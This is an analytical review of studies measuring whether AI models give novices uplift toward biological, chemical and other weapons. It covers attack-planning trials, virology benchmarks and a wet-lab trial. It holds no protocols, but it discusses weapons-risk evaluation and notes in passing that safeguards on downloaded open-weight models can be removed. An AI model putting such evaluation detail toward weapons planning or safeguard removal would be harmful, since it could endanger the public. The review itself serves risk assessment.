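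Experts also rated the model's teaching against that of an instructor with a doctorate. It reached that level in 69% of ratings for chemical weapons, 68% for radiological, 26% for nuclear and 19% for biological, all above the passing mark of 10%. Chemical weapons had the highest share, yet the model gave no material uplift there. Good teaching doesn't guarantee a better plan, since a learner may find an equally good explanation with a search engine, or may not know how to use either explanation.

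Another test compared the experts' estimates with how often past plots succeeded. Radiological plans passed because experts gave them an average 23% chance of delivering the weapon, well above the 7% of known radiological plots in which someone used the weapon. Chemical plans failed because their estimate was 11%, below the 55% of known chemical plots in which someone used the weapon. An 11% estimate would have passed for radiological plans. The 7% figure is based on only three successes in 42 plots. The test also covers only plans written or revised with the model, so it can't show what the model added.

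Before the model's wider release, Amazon trained it on examples aimed at the radiological weakness and updated the system that filters its conversations. In a retest under the same framework, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The paper gives no numbers for the retest, so readers can't tell whether the uplift vanished or fell just below the thresholds. They also can't tell how much of the change came from training rather than the filter, which matters if someone later gets round the filter.

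### What to compare with when capable models are free

Amazon's team defined material uplift as a gain over what people could achieve with other publicly available research or tools. Taken literally, those tools include any good AI model that people can download for free, but the comparison group had only a search engine.

In a November 2026 trial described in its *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus in a laboratory. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. None of the participants had a search engine, and there was no group without AI.

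Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users. The averages were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection acknowledges that the difference isn't statistically significant. It still concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices, which doesn't follow, because a trial without an AI-free group can't measure the uplift from either model. Such a trial is also meant to detect high scorers like the Kimi user, and one in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

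Beam may have scored lower because it refused requests, not because it knew less. In the same report, the two models scored almost the same on a written test about laboratory work with human pathogens, but Beam refused far more high-risk biological requests than Kimi did. If refusals explain the gap, it could disappear once someone removes the safeguards from a downloaded copy. For an open-weight model, a trial with the refusals removed would be more informative.

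Still, Reflection's question was reasonable, because withholding a model prevents little if attackers can already download an equally capable one, such as Kimi K3. Suppose people score 20 points with a search engine, 35 with the best open-weight model and 38 with a new model. The new model's developer can fairly say that releasing it adds three points. But a government deciding how much to spend on guarding laboratories needs to know the 18-point difference between the new model and a search engine.

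A trial with all three groups would provide both numbers. It would need more people, especially to detect a difference as small as three points. But without the search-engine group, a series of three-point increases could go unnoticed (the "boiling frog" problem).

Even the comparison group limited to search engines is becoming unrealistic. In its 2024 trial, OpenAI had to threaten participants in this group with disqualification if they used any generative AI, including the AI answers built into search engines. Searching without AI was close to how most people used the internet at the time, but by late 2026 more than a billion people use AI, and researchers have to create AI-free conditions specially for their experiments.

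### The charge that these studies were immature

Some early critics thought these trials were getting more attention than they deserved. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four planning studies and found small samples, incomplete reporting and methods at an early stage of development. In one of the four, a 2023 classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, students planned an attack with chatbots, but there was no comparison group. For another, on Claude 3, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without full details of its methods or statistics. RAND had not tested anyone who had a language model but no internet access. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had worked on three of the four studies.

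Peppin and colleagues' most important objection was that access to information is an early step among many in a biological attack. They knew of no experiment connecting better information with success at the later steps, which require equipment, materials and laboratory skill. They concluded that the available models did not meaningfully increase the risk of such an attack.

The criticisms were fair, but they also undercut the conclusion, because trials that small and immature couldn't establish either danger or safety. OpenAI's results were compatible with anything from no uplift to a fairly substantial one. It would have been better to conclude that nobody had yet measured the uplift well.

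Later trials fixed some of the faults, though not consistently:

| Trial | People | Working time | Comparison group | Who graded or designed the grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 45, in teams | Up to 80 hours | Internet | Eight experts, two from RAND and two from Gryphon |
| OpenAI | 100 | Up to 5 hours | Internet | Gryphon |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 per group | Up to 2 days | Basic internet | Deloitte |
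| Amazon, 2026 | 527 | 6 hours, plus 4 to revise | Search engine | Independent ratings by 67 experts |
| Reflection, 2026 | 20 | 5 hours | Another AI model | Nemesys |

Amazon's team dealt with sample size most convincingly. They also set their decision rule before collecting data, didn't tell graders which group had written each plan, and asked for plans that ran from acquisition to the attack. Anthropic removed the safeguards that had made RAND's results hard to interpret. Reflection tested people who had only a language model, but like the 2023 classroom exercise, it was weakened by the lack of an internet comparison.

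The field still relies on a few contractors. Gryphon Scientific worked on most of the earlier studies. Deloitte bought it in April 2024 and then graded Anthropic's 2025 trial. Nemesys then took part in both the Amazon and Reflection trials. There may be few other firms with the right expertise and security procedures, and nothing suggests that these did poor work. But if a contractor has a mistaken idea of what makes a plan feasible, it will carry that mistake from one trial to the next, and the trials' results will agree because they share it.

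A newer concern is that these trials, apart from RAND's, lasted two days or less, while a real attacker might plan for months. Amazon's team told graders to make allowances for bare outlines if the writer could plausibly have filled in the details. That reduces the penalty for brevity, but it doesn't give the comparison group the weeks of reading that put one RAND team ahead of the others.

### Nobody carries out the plan

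All of these trials end with a written plan. An expert estimates whether it would work, but nobody tests that estimate. Amazon's team call this an irreducible property of such research, since no responsible researcher could let participants carry out their plans.

Experts' estimates can differ widely. For the biological plans in Amazon's study, the technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%. The operational experts, who knew about terrorism and security rather than biology, put it at about 20%. Amazon's team used the lower figure for their reliability test, and the biological plans fell short of the 4% threshold. With the higher figure, they would have passed easily. Better statistics can't resolve this kind of disagreement, because it is about how hard the task is in the real world.

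Graders' scores probably depend a good deal on their views about tacit knowledge. Someone persuaded by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of failed weapons programmes will doubt that a novice could follow even an excellent plan. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and argue that language models can put into words the elements that make such projects succeed. RAND published their paper less than two years after its own report found no significant uplift. Brent and McKelvey argue from cases rather than from a new trial, and success with explosives is only indirect evidence about viruses, but a grader who accepted their argument would probably score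 the same plan higher.

After their own trial, OpenAI's researchers doubted that planning was the main obstacle. Participants found step-by-step protocols for quite dangerous agents on the ordinary internet more easily than the researchers had expected, yet bioterrorism remains rare. The researchers suspected that laboratory access and expertise were more likely bottlenecks. If so, even a large improvement in planning might add little to the chance of a successful attack. But the rarity of bioterrorism is weak evidence that it is difficult, because it might also mean that very few people want to try.

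Researchers could at least check how well graders can tell which plans will work. They could ask experts to score novices' written plans for harmless laboratory work, then let the novices attempt it and see whether the highest-scoring plans were the ones that worked.

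## Tests of knowledge and problem-solving on a screen

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with agreed answers. Researchers count how many a model gets right, which avoids the guesswork of an expert judging whether an attack plan would work. They can repeat the test on each new model within days.

Most benchmarks test a model alone, so their scores don't measure uplift directly. If a model correctly answers 60% of questions about failed experiments, someone using it might score lower because they describe the problem badly or reject a correct answer, or higher because they can question several models and look things up. The score also doesn't show how well that person would do without the model. The model could help a great deal if they would get 5% with a search engine, but hardly at all if they would get 55%.

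Whoever wrote the test question has already picked out the relevant details and described them in the right vocabulary, which a novice whose experiment has just failed has to do alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026, similarly says that benchmarks built from the charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work, where experiments fail and observations conflict.

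### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's main benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), tries to measure tacit knowledge with written questions. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Each of the remaining 322 questions describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and about two-thirds include an image. SecureBio left out the most hazardous material and says the test doesn't measure hazard as such, because researchers use all of these methods every day for beneficial work.

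The first results, in 2025, surprised SecureBio. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them attempted.

The scoring is probably part of the reason specialists got fewer than a quarter of the questions right. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes each question as a list of four to ten statements, from which the person or model has to identify all the true ones. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time will get a seven-statement question right only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷), if the errors are independent. At 90% per statement, the figure is 48%. A modest advantage on each statement can therefore double the score, so o3 didn't necessarily know twice as much virology as the virologists.

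Another explanation, from SecureBio, is that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on. Individual virologists often miss that consensus, but a model trained on the whole field's writing is good at reproducing it. On this view, using the model is more like asking several colleagues than asking one. But the key becomes less reliable for measuring models when they outperform the people who wrote it. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the models or the key were wrong.

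### Fifty-seven novices at a computer

In 2025, researchers from Scale AI (a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers), SecureBio and two universities gave 57 novices tasks from eight biology benchmarks, including the VCT. Some participants had only the internet, and others also had several language models. The results appeared in February 2026 as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

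Ten of the novices came from fields such as English, film and psychology. They answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They usually did one long coding or design task each, either with a model or without one. Some people in both groups had tested language models before, so they were probably better at using them than most novices.

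Time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for a VCT question to 13 hours for a long virology exercise. The models were the leading ones of early and mid-2025, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received a third of all messages.

The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The gain is large and unlikely to be due to chance, though the novices with models still got more than four-fifths of their answers wrong by this measure.

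Expert scores were available for four of the benchmarks, and novices with models beat the experts on three. On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices with only the internet 5.1%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the three groups scored 41.3%, 31.0% and 10.4%, respectively. Experts did better on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, scoring 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models.

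However, the comparison favours the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes on these three tests, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Some of the experts would surely have improved with another hour. The result still matters, because an attacker without training may have plenty of time and no expert to ask. But it doesn't show that a novice with a model is better at virology than a virologist.

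Another weakness is the small number of participants. On most of the written tests, two people attempted each question, and all of them came from the same group of ten. Even hundreds of answers from so few people are limited evidence about novices in general.

Models made no significant difference on the long virology exercise, where the average score was 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Everyone had received the key scientific paper beforehand, and the researchers suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, much of the models' benefit on the other tasks may have come from helping people find the right information. The evidence for this is thin, because only 15 people did the exercise and the organisers accidentally left a section out of the instructions.

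### Why a novice can score below the model

On two biology tests, the best model working alone scored higher than novices who had models. It scored 49.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, almost twice the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, it scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for the novices.

Part of this gap arises because the researchers picked out the best model after seeing the results, which participants choosing among several models could not do. On the human pathogen test, novices with models scored 41.3%, about the same as the average model (41.1%).

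The participants' habits probably explain much of the rest. About 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A novice who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one will sometimes reject the right one, even though verification is usually sensible. In this study, novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The researchers also think that many participants didn't know how to get the best results from a model.

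Ben Ouagrham-Gormley worried that learners without the basics would accept bad guidance. Here, some of them apparently rejected good guidance, which comes from the same inability to judge it. Participants were also overconfident in their own answers. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

People seemed to improve on the models' own results in only one test, Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of very hard questions. Novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. The researchers attribute the difference to the back-and-forth between person and model. But this is weak evidence, because a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online and only one person attempted each question.

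Across these three tests, the novices' score ranged from about 50% to about 130% of the best model's score, so a user's score can't be estimated by applying a fixed ratio to the model's.

### Scores in December 2026

The models in that study are now well behind the frontier. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, had already found rapid progress among 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The top score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled in that time. Scores on the full test have kept rising:

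| Who took the VCT | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists | About 22% |
| Novices with 2025 models | 27.7% |
| o3 alone, 2025 | 43.8% |
| A pre-release OpenAI model alone, April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone, 2026 | About 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra alone, November 2026 | About 61% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the novices attempted only 60 of the questions and the experts attempted only those in their own specialities. Still, SecureBio reported that a model that scored 52.0% had outscored every expert who had taken the test.

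The latest results are in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December. OpenAI's new flagship model far exceeded the median expert on all of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks. It scored slightly higher than earlier models on the human pathogen test but lower on the molecular biology test and on World-Class Biology, which covers highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct step change in biological capability.

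These scores leave out questions the model refused to answer. If a model refused 20 questions out of 100 and answered 48 of the others correctly, it would score 60% (48 out of 80), not 48%. SecureBio points out that scores calculated this way don't measure the help available through the ordinary product.

A high score can also exaggerate what a model knows. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that a model may have met similar questions in its training data, and that simple statistics, such as the length of a sequence, are enough to solve some genetic-sequence benchmarks. SecureBio made a second version of the VCT that is harder to solve through shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that version too, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its result.

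OpenAI has tried a different defence against memorisation. Seven academics supplied 21 experimental results that they had not yet made public, and the model had to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes this among several newer tests. The model can't have memorised unpublished results, but 21 is a very small sample.

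Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, because a question that nearly every model gets right no longer separates strong models from weak ones. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio researcher Cai described many biology evaluations as "pretty much saturated". In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this problem using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates weak from strong test-takers. They found that many tasks were no longer informative, but a harder group still distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in these harder tasks, which should in theory matter more to real-world risk.

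An average score can hide progress on hard questions. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions that every model answers correctly and 20 hard ones. If one model gets four of the hard questions right and its successor gets ten, the total rises only from 84 to 90, even though the successor answered two and a half times as many hard questions correctly.

### Starting from the attack

A more basic complaint about benchmarks is that their designers collect biology questions without asking which ones an attacker would need answered. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that fails 75% of a benchmark's questions. If the 25% it answers correctly cover one weapons-related task fairly completely, the low score understates the danger. A score can also overstate the danger, because when 20 questions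 all depend on the same ability, one small improvement in a model counts 20 times.

The team came from Frontier Design Group and Nemesys Insights, the contractor in the Amazon and Reflection planning trials. They first worked with ten biosecurity experts to divide a bacterial attack into 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote questions that an attacker might ask about each task. The team cut nearly 3,000 questions down to 1,361, partly by removing those that people could easily answer without AI.

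The framework covers operational matters as well as technical ones, including the decision to attack and the need for secrecy. Most biology benchmarks would miss a model that was mediocre at microbiology but good at organising a plot. The non-experts were included for a similar reason. A small group of extremists will ask simpler questions than a state's weapons scientists, and a benchmark made only of advanced questions won't show how much a model helps such a group, though its simple questions may look just like a student's.

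Ackerman and colleagues published the categories and elements but restricted the ordered list of tasks to vetted users, because an attacker might use it as a blueprint. That was the right decision, but it means that few outsiders can check whether the tasks are well chosen. Such checks would be useful because, as the team acknowledge, nobody who designs these benchmarks has, as far as they know, ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so the designers have to reason from past cases. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot run of the finished benchmark.

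### From a score to a risk

A benchmark score, even on a test built around an attack, does not show how likely it is that someone will be harmed. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, made this gap the main subject of an August 2026 review of hundreds of papers. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines what these evaluations measure, how their scores relate to real-world risk and what work remains.

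Turner had set out part of the reasoning in March, in the essay *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026). It compares the novices' large gains at a computer with the lack of a significant gain in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Turner concluded that the cognitive bottlenecks to dangerous biology were breaking down faster than the physical ones. The two studies suggest that the cognitive barrier is now lower than the physical one. They provide less evidence about how fast either is falling, because each study measured performance at only one point in time.

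The essay also identifies a case that neither study covered, in which a novice uses AI to design the work and trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. Skill on a screen would then matter far more, because the novice would not need manual skill.

Strength on one screen-based test also doesn't guarantee strength on another. OpenAI asked two pandemic scientists to explore, under tight security, whether GPT-6.2 Astra could come up with new biological threats. In a passage that Turner quotes, they judged it weak at this, although it scores almost three times as high as virologists on the VCT. The VCT tests troubleshooting of standard methods, which is a different ability from inventing something new. Another of the new tests simulates weeks of laboratory work, and OpenAI says it has no threshold yet for concerning uplift on that test.

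Developers of screen-based tests can argue that no other method keeps pace with new models. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, recommends scoring by algorithm where possible, so that results don't depend on who marks them and evaluators can test many models quickly. SecureBio runs every model through the same procedure and posts the results on a public dashboard that covers more than three years and nine companies. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. By contrast, participants in Hong and colleagues' study spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and when the results came out in February 2026, the models they had used were no longer new.

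Repeated testing also avoids the "boiling frog" problem, because the experts' score on the VCT is a fixed baseline.

The case for using these tests as an early warning is strong, but they worked best when models were weak. A model that couldn't troubleshoot an experiment on paper was unlikely to be much help to someone at a laboratory bench, so a low score was fairly reassuring, provided the testers had drawn out the model's best performance. A high score never proved that a model would be much help at the bench. The leading models now score far above the expert baseline on the VCT, so it can no longer provide that reassurance about them, and it is mainly useful for comparing models and tracking the trend.

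A test result also has to come early enough to serve as a warning. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist on the VCT. SecureBio discovered this about a year later, because the test didn't exist when the model was released.

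## Hands-on trials in laboratories and computer networks

In a hands-on trial, people with little training attempt real technical work, such as growing cells or breaking into a practice network, and researchers check whether it worked. Graders of attack plans, by contrast, have to guess whether a step would succeed.

These trials give the most direct evidence on whether people gain skills of their own, although participants usually have access to the model until the end. Few trials exist because each takes months to prepare and run.

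### Two small pilots

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory work, some with a version of Claude and the rest with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, which it took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a bottleneck than many people had suggested. The work was fairly easy, so this is weak evidence. A model also can't improve results much when nearly everyone in the comparison group succeeds without it.

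In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task using common laboratory bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. Three of those five succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, the group using it would still have at least three of the four successes about a quarter of the time.

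After a second attempt, the totals were four and two. (The paper gives the second total as three, but its counts add up to two.) The researchers helped anyone who got stuck, so these figures don't show how well people would have managed alone.

In early laboratory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on machines that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to solve this problem, but some people said reading its long answers slowed them down.

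The Los Alamos team recommended that future trials use tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI, so that there is room for improvement. Such tasks may also be too hard with AI. In the largest trial so far, hardly anyone completed the hardest test with or without it.

### The Active Site trial

Anthropic also said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced the study as one of the most comprehensive of its kind. It is almost certainly the trial Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, since their paper lists the Forum and Sentinel Bio as funders. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

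AI developers therefore helped pay for the most important public test of whether their products give novices dangerous skills, and the Forum had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design, and the team took unusual care to prevent bias. They registered their main measure before the work began and wrote their analysis code before learning who was in which group. Couriers collected the participants' samples and shuffled the two groups' together, so the scientists judging them couldn't tell who had used AI.

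The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose what they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

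All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, with filters blocking chatbots and the AI answers in search results. Four people in this second group admitted to occasionally using AI tools for study, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

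The main measure was whether someone completed all three "core" tasks, which together stand in for the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were low-risk, and the virus that participants made can't replicate on its own. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
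|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Core: growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Extension: measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group completed the core tasks, and four in the AI group did. The difference is far from statistically significant (P = 0.759). Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, so this result can't show whether the models made participants do worse.

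The strongest single result for the AI group was in growing cells, where its lead just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059) and its members succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the lead was significant (80% to 63%). But this comparison leaves out everyone who gave up, and having a chatbot may affect why people give up. The team also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so one significant result isn't very surprising.

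### What nine completions can rule out

Nine people completed the core tasks, and two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead. Even with so few completions, it is very unlikely that mid-2025 models could have got a quarter of such novices through these tasks under these conditions, because four successes among the AI group's 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of roughly 2% to 13%.

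Many experts had expected the AI group to do better. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people, including superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), biosecurity experts and virologists. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group (about 21 people) would finish. The trial's planners had assumed higher rates, 19% and 40%, when they chose the number of participants.

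The trial can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. Hong and colleagues calculated that if the models had tripled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 73% chance of detecting it. Doubling the number of people capable of a rare and catastrophic attack would be serious.

The successes were also concentrated among a few people. Participants could attempt the virus task only after succeeding with the cells. If success at the virus task were unrelated to success at assembling DNA, only about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the AI group would have completed all three core tasks. The actual figures were two to three times as high, presumably because a few people were good at everything. The main result therefore depends heavily on which group those few people were assigned to, and random assignment could easily have split them unevenly.

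Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It pulls the estimates of how much AI helps with each task towards one another, so that a task with many successes informs the estimate for a task with few. The model also accounts for some people being better at all the tasks. For a "typical" task of this kind, it estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1.

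That upper limit of 2.62 applies to the predicted gain on a single new task. It is easy to confuse with the upper limit for the main result (0.24 to 2.62), which happens to be the same number but is for completing all three core tasks and is based on only the nine completions. The gain across a whole attack could exceed the limit for one task, because gains at several tasks can compound.

The same statistical model estimated a 1.32-fold gain for the core sequence, although the AI group completed it slightly less often. The estimate is higher because the model also uses results from tasks at which the AI group did better. That is reasonable if AI helps with all laboratory work in much the same way, but it is less convincing here because the AI models seem to have helped people much more with growing cells than with assembling DNA. The team also chose this analysis after seeing how few people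 had finished. The evidence best supports a modest benefit, though no benefit at all remains quite possible.

### Getting further without finishing

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final step of assembling DNA. Active Site's shorter account lists 17 steps, with the AI group ahead at 16.

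The 21 leads out of 22 are weaker evidence than they seem because the counts are not independent. Nobody can reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, so an early lead tends to persist in later counts. An analysis that accounted for this ordering still found an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

More people in the AI group started each task, and they first requested DNA-assembly materials sooner, but they weren't noticeably quicker to request the right ones. A chatbot seems to have helped people work out where to begin without making them much better at avoiding mistakes.

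Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills, such as judging whether cells look healthy, may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

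The participants may also have used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture to a model. It isn't clear that this hurt their results much, because neither heavier use nor uploading more pictures predicted success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

The trial's conditions were easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to equip a laboratory, obtain supplies or link the tasks into one continuous process, and the organisers simplified some of the tasks. But participants had only 156 hours, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask another person for help. One of the trial's senior authors writes in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what would happen in the real world. The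 author also points out that the trial tested only one kind of threat, a novice following established methods. A trained scientist attempting something new might benefit in quite different ways, and testing that would be much harder.

### Does the result show that practice can't be replaced?

Well before the Active Site trial, sceptics argued that physical obstacles would stop a novice no matter how good the AI model was. Epoch AI wrote that developers' tests didn't properly address this view and that doing so would probably require hands-on trials. When the results came out, some people took them as proof that the sceptics were right.

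Models of the same generation had beaten virologists at written troubleshooting, and in the screen-based study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) they had more than tripled novices' accuracy. At the bench, that help largely disappeared. This contrast is the basis for arguing that novices at the bench lacked tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice. Experienced scientists may have a similar problem. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory.

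The internet group's success rate is better evidence of how hard it is to acquire tacit knowledge than the lack of a difference between the groups, because both groups started without that knowledge and had eight weeks to practise. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher or a chatbot, although people traditionally learn this skill from a mentor and the team had expected it to be difficult. But only 12% produced the virus. Beginners can apparently pick up some tacit knowledge alone, but other parts of the work stop most of them.

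*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio, argues against treating everything from handling liquids to diagnosing a completely new failure as one barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Their estimates are weeks to months for running a long procedure in the right order, months to years for adapting it to local conditions, and years for solving undocumented problems. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and note that thousands of students acquire these every year.

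The distinction is useful, and the trial's results partly support it. About four-fifths of participants passed the warm-up task, which tested a basic manual technique. The claim about the simplest routes to misuse is harder to check from public evidence, and the comparison with students is weak because most students have teachers, working equipment and classmates to copy, which someone working in secret has to do without. The trial also gives the sceptics some support. Parry and colleagues surveyed 17 virologists, who predicted that 30% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, more than four times the real figure. The sample was small, but the virologists seem to have underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner.

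### What the chat transcripts showed

If the models gave bad advice, the trial can't show whether good advice would have been enough. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks that addressed this point. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) concentrated on DNA assembly, the only task on which the AI group did worse.

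Before doing any laboratory work on this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and decide how to join them. These choices required no manual skill, so a language model should have been useful for making them.

According to the original records, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task. The other 44 seemed to know what to do but lack the skill to do it.

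The notebooks told a different story. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, of which the correct ones were only some, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used an unsuitable method. That left 29 people whose attempts could have worked:

| | Original records | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made choices that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
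| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on stage | 21% | 41% |

More than half of the apparent failures of skill may have begun as planning mistakes, and models may often have contributed to them. The transcripts show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and coped much better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift.

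The 41% success rate is probably too high for novices in general, because people who chose the right pieces were probably more careful or more able than those who didn't, and may also have been better at the practical work. The figure covers only the AI group, so it doesn't measure uplift. The hands-on work remained a large obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable choice still failed.

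By a rough estimate from the published success rates, replacing the bad advice on assembling DNA with good advice could have doubled or even tripled the share of the AI group that completed all three core tasks, but most participants would still have failed. About 14 people in the group produced the virus, but only four people, or 5% of the group, completed all three tasks. Most of the other ten presumably failed at assembling DNA. If all ten had received good advice and succeeded at the 41% rate, about four more people would have finished, raising the total to about 10%. If all ten had succeeded, the total would have been 18%, and a higher rate would have required more people to produce the virus.

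These estimates are about participants in 2025, and a correct answer from a newer model does not show that a novice would succeed with it. The novice may misunderstand the answer, reject it as some participants in the screen-based study did, or follow it and then spoil the sample. With a better first answer, the novice will also reach later problems that few participants reached in 2025, and nobody knows how well the models would help with those. Better advice about assembling DNA also does not show that someone could obtain the materials, equip a laboratory or combine the tasks into one process.

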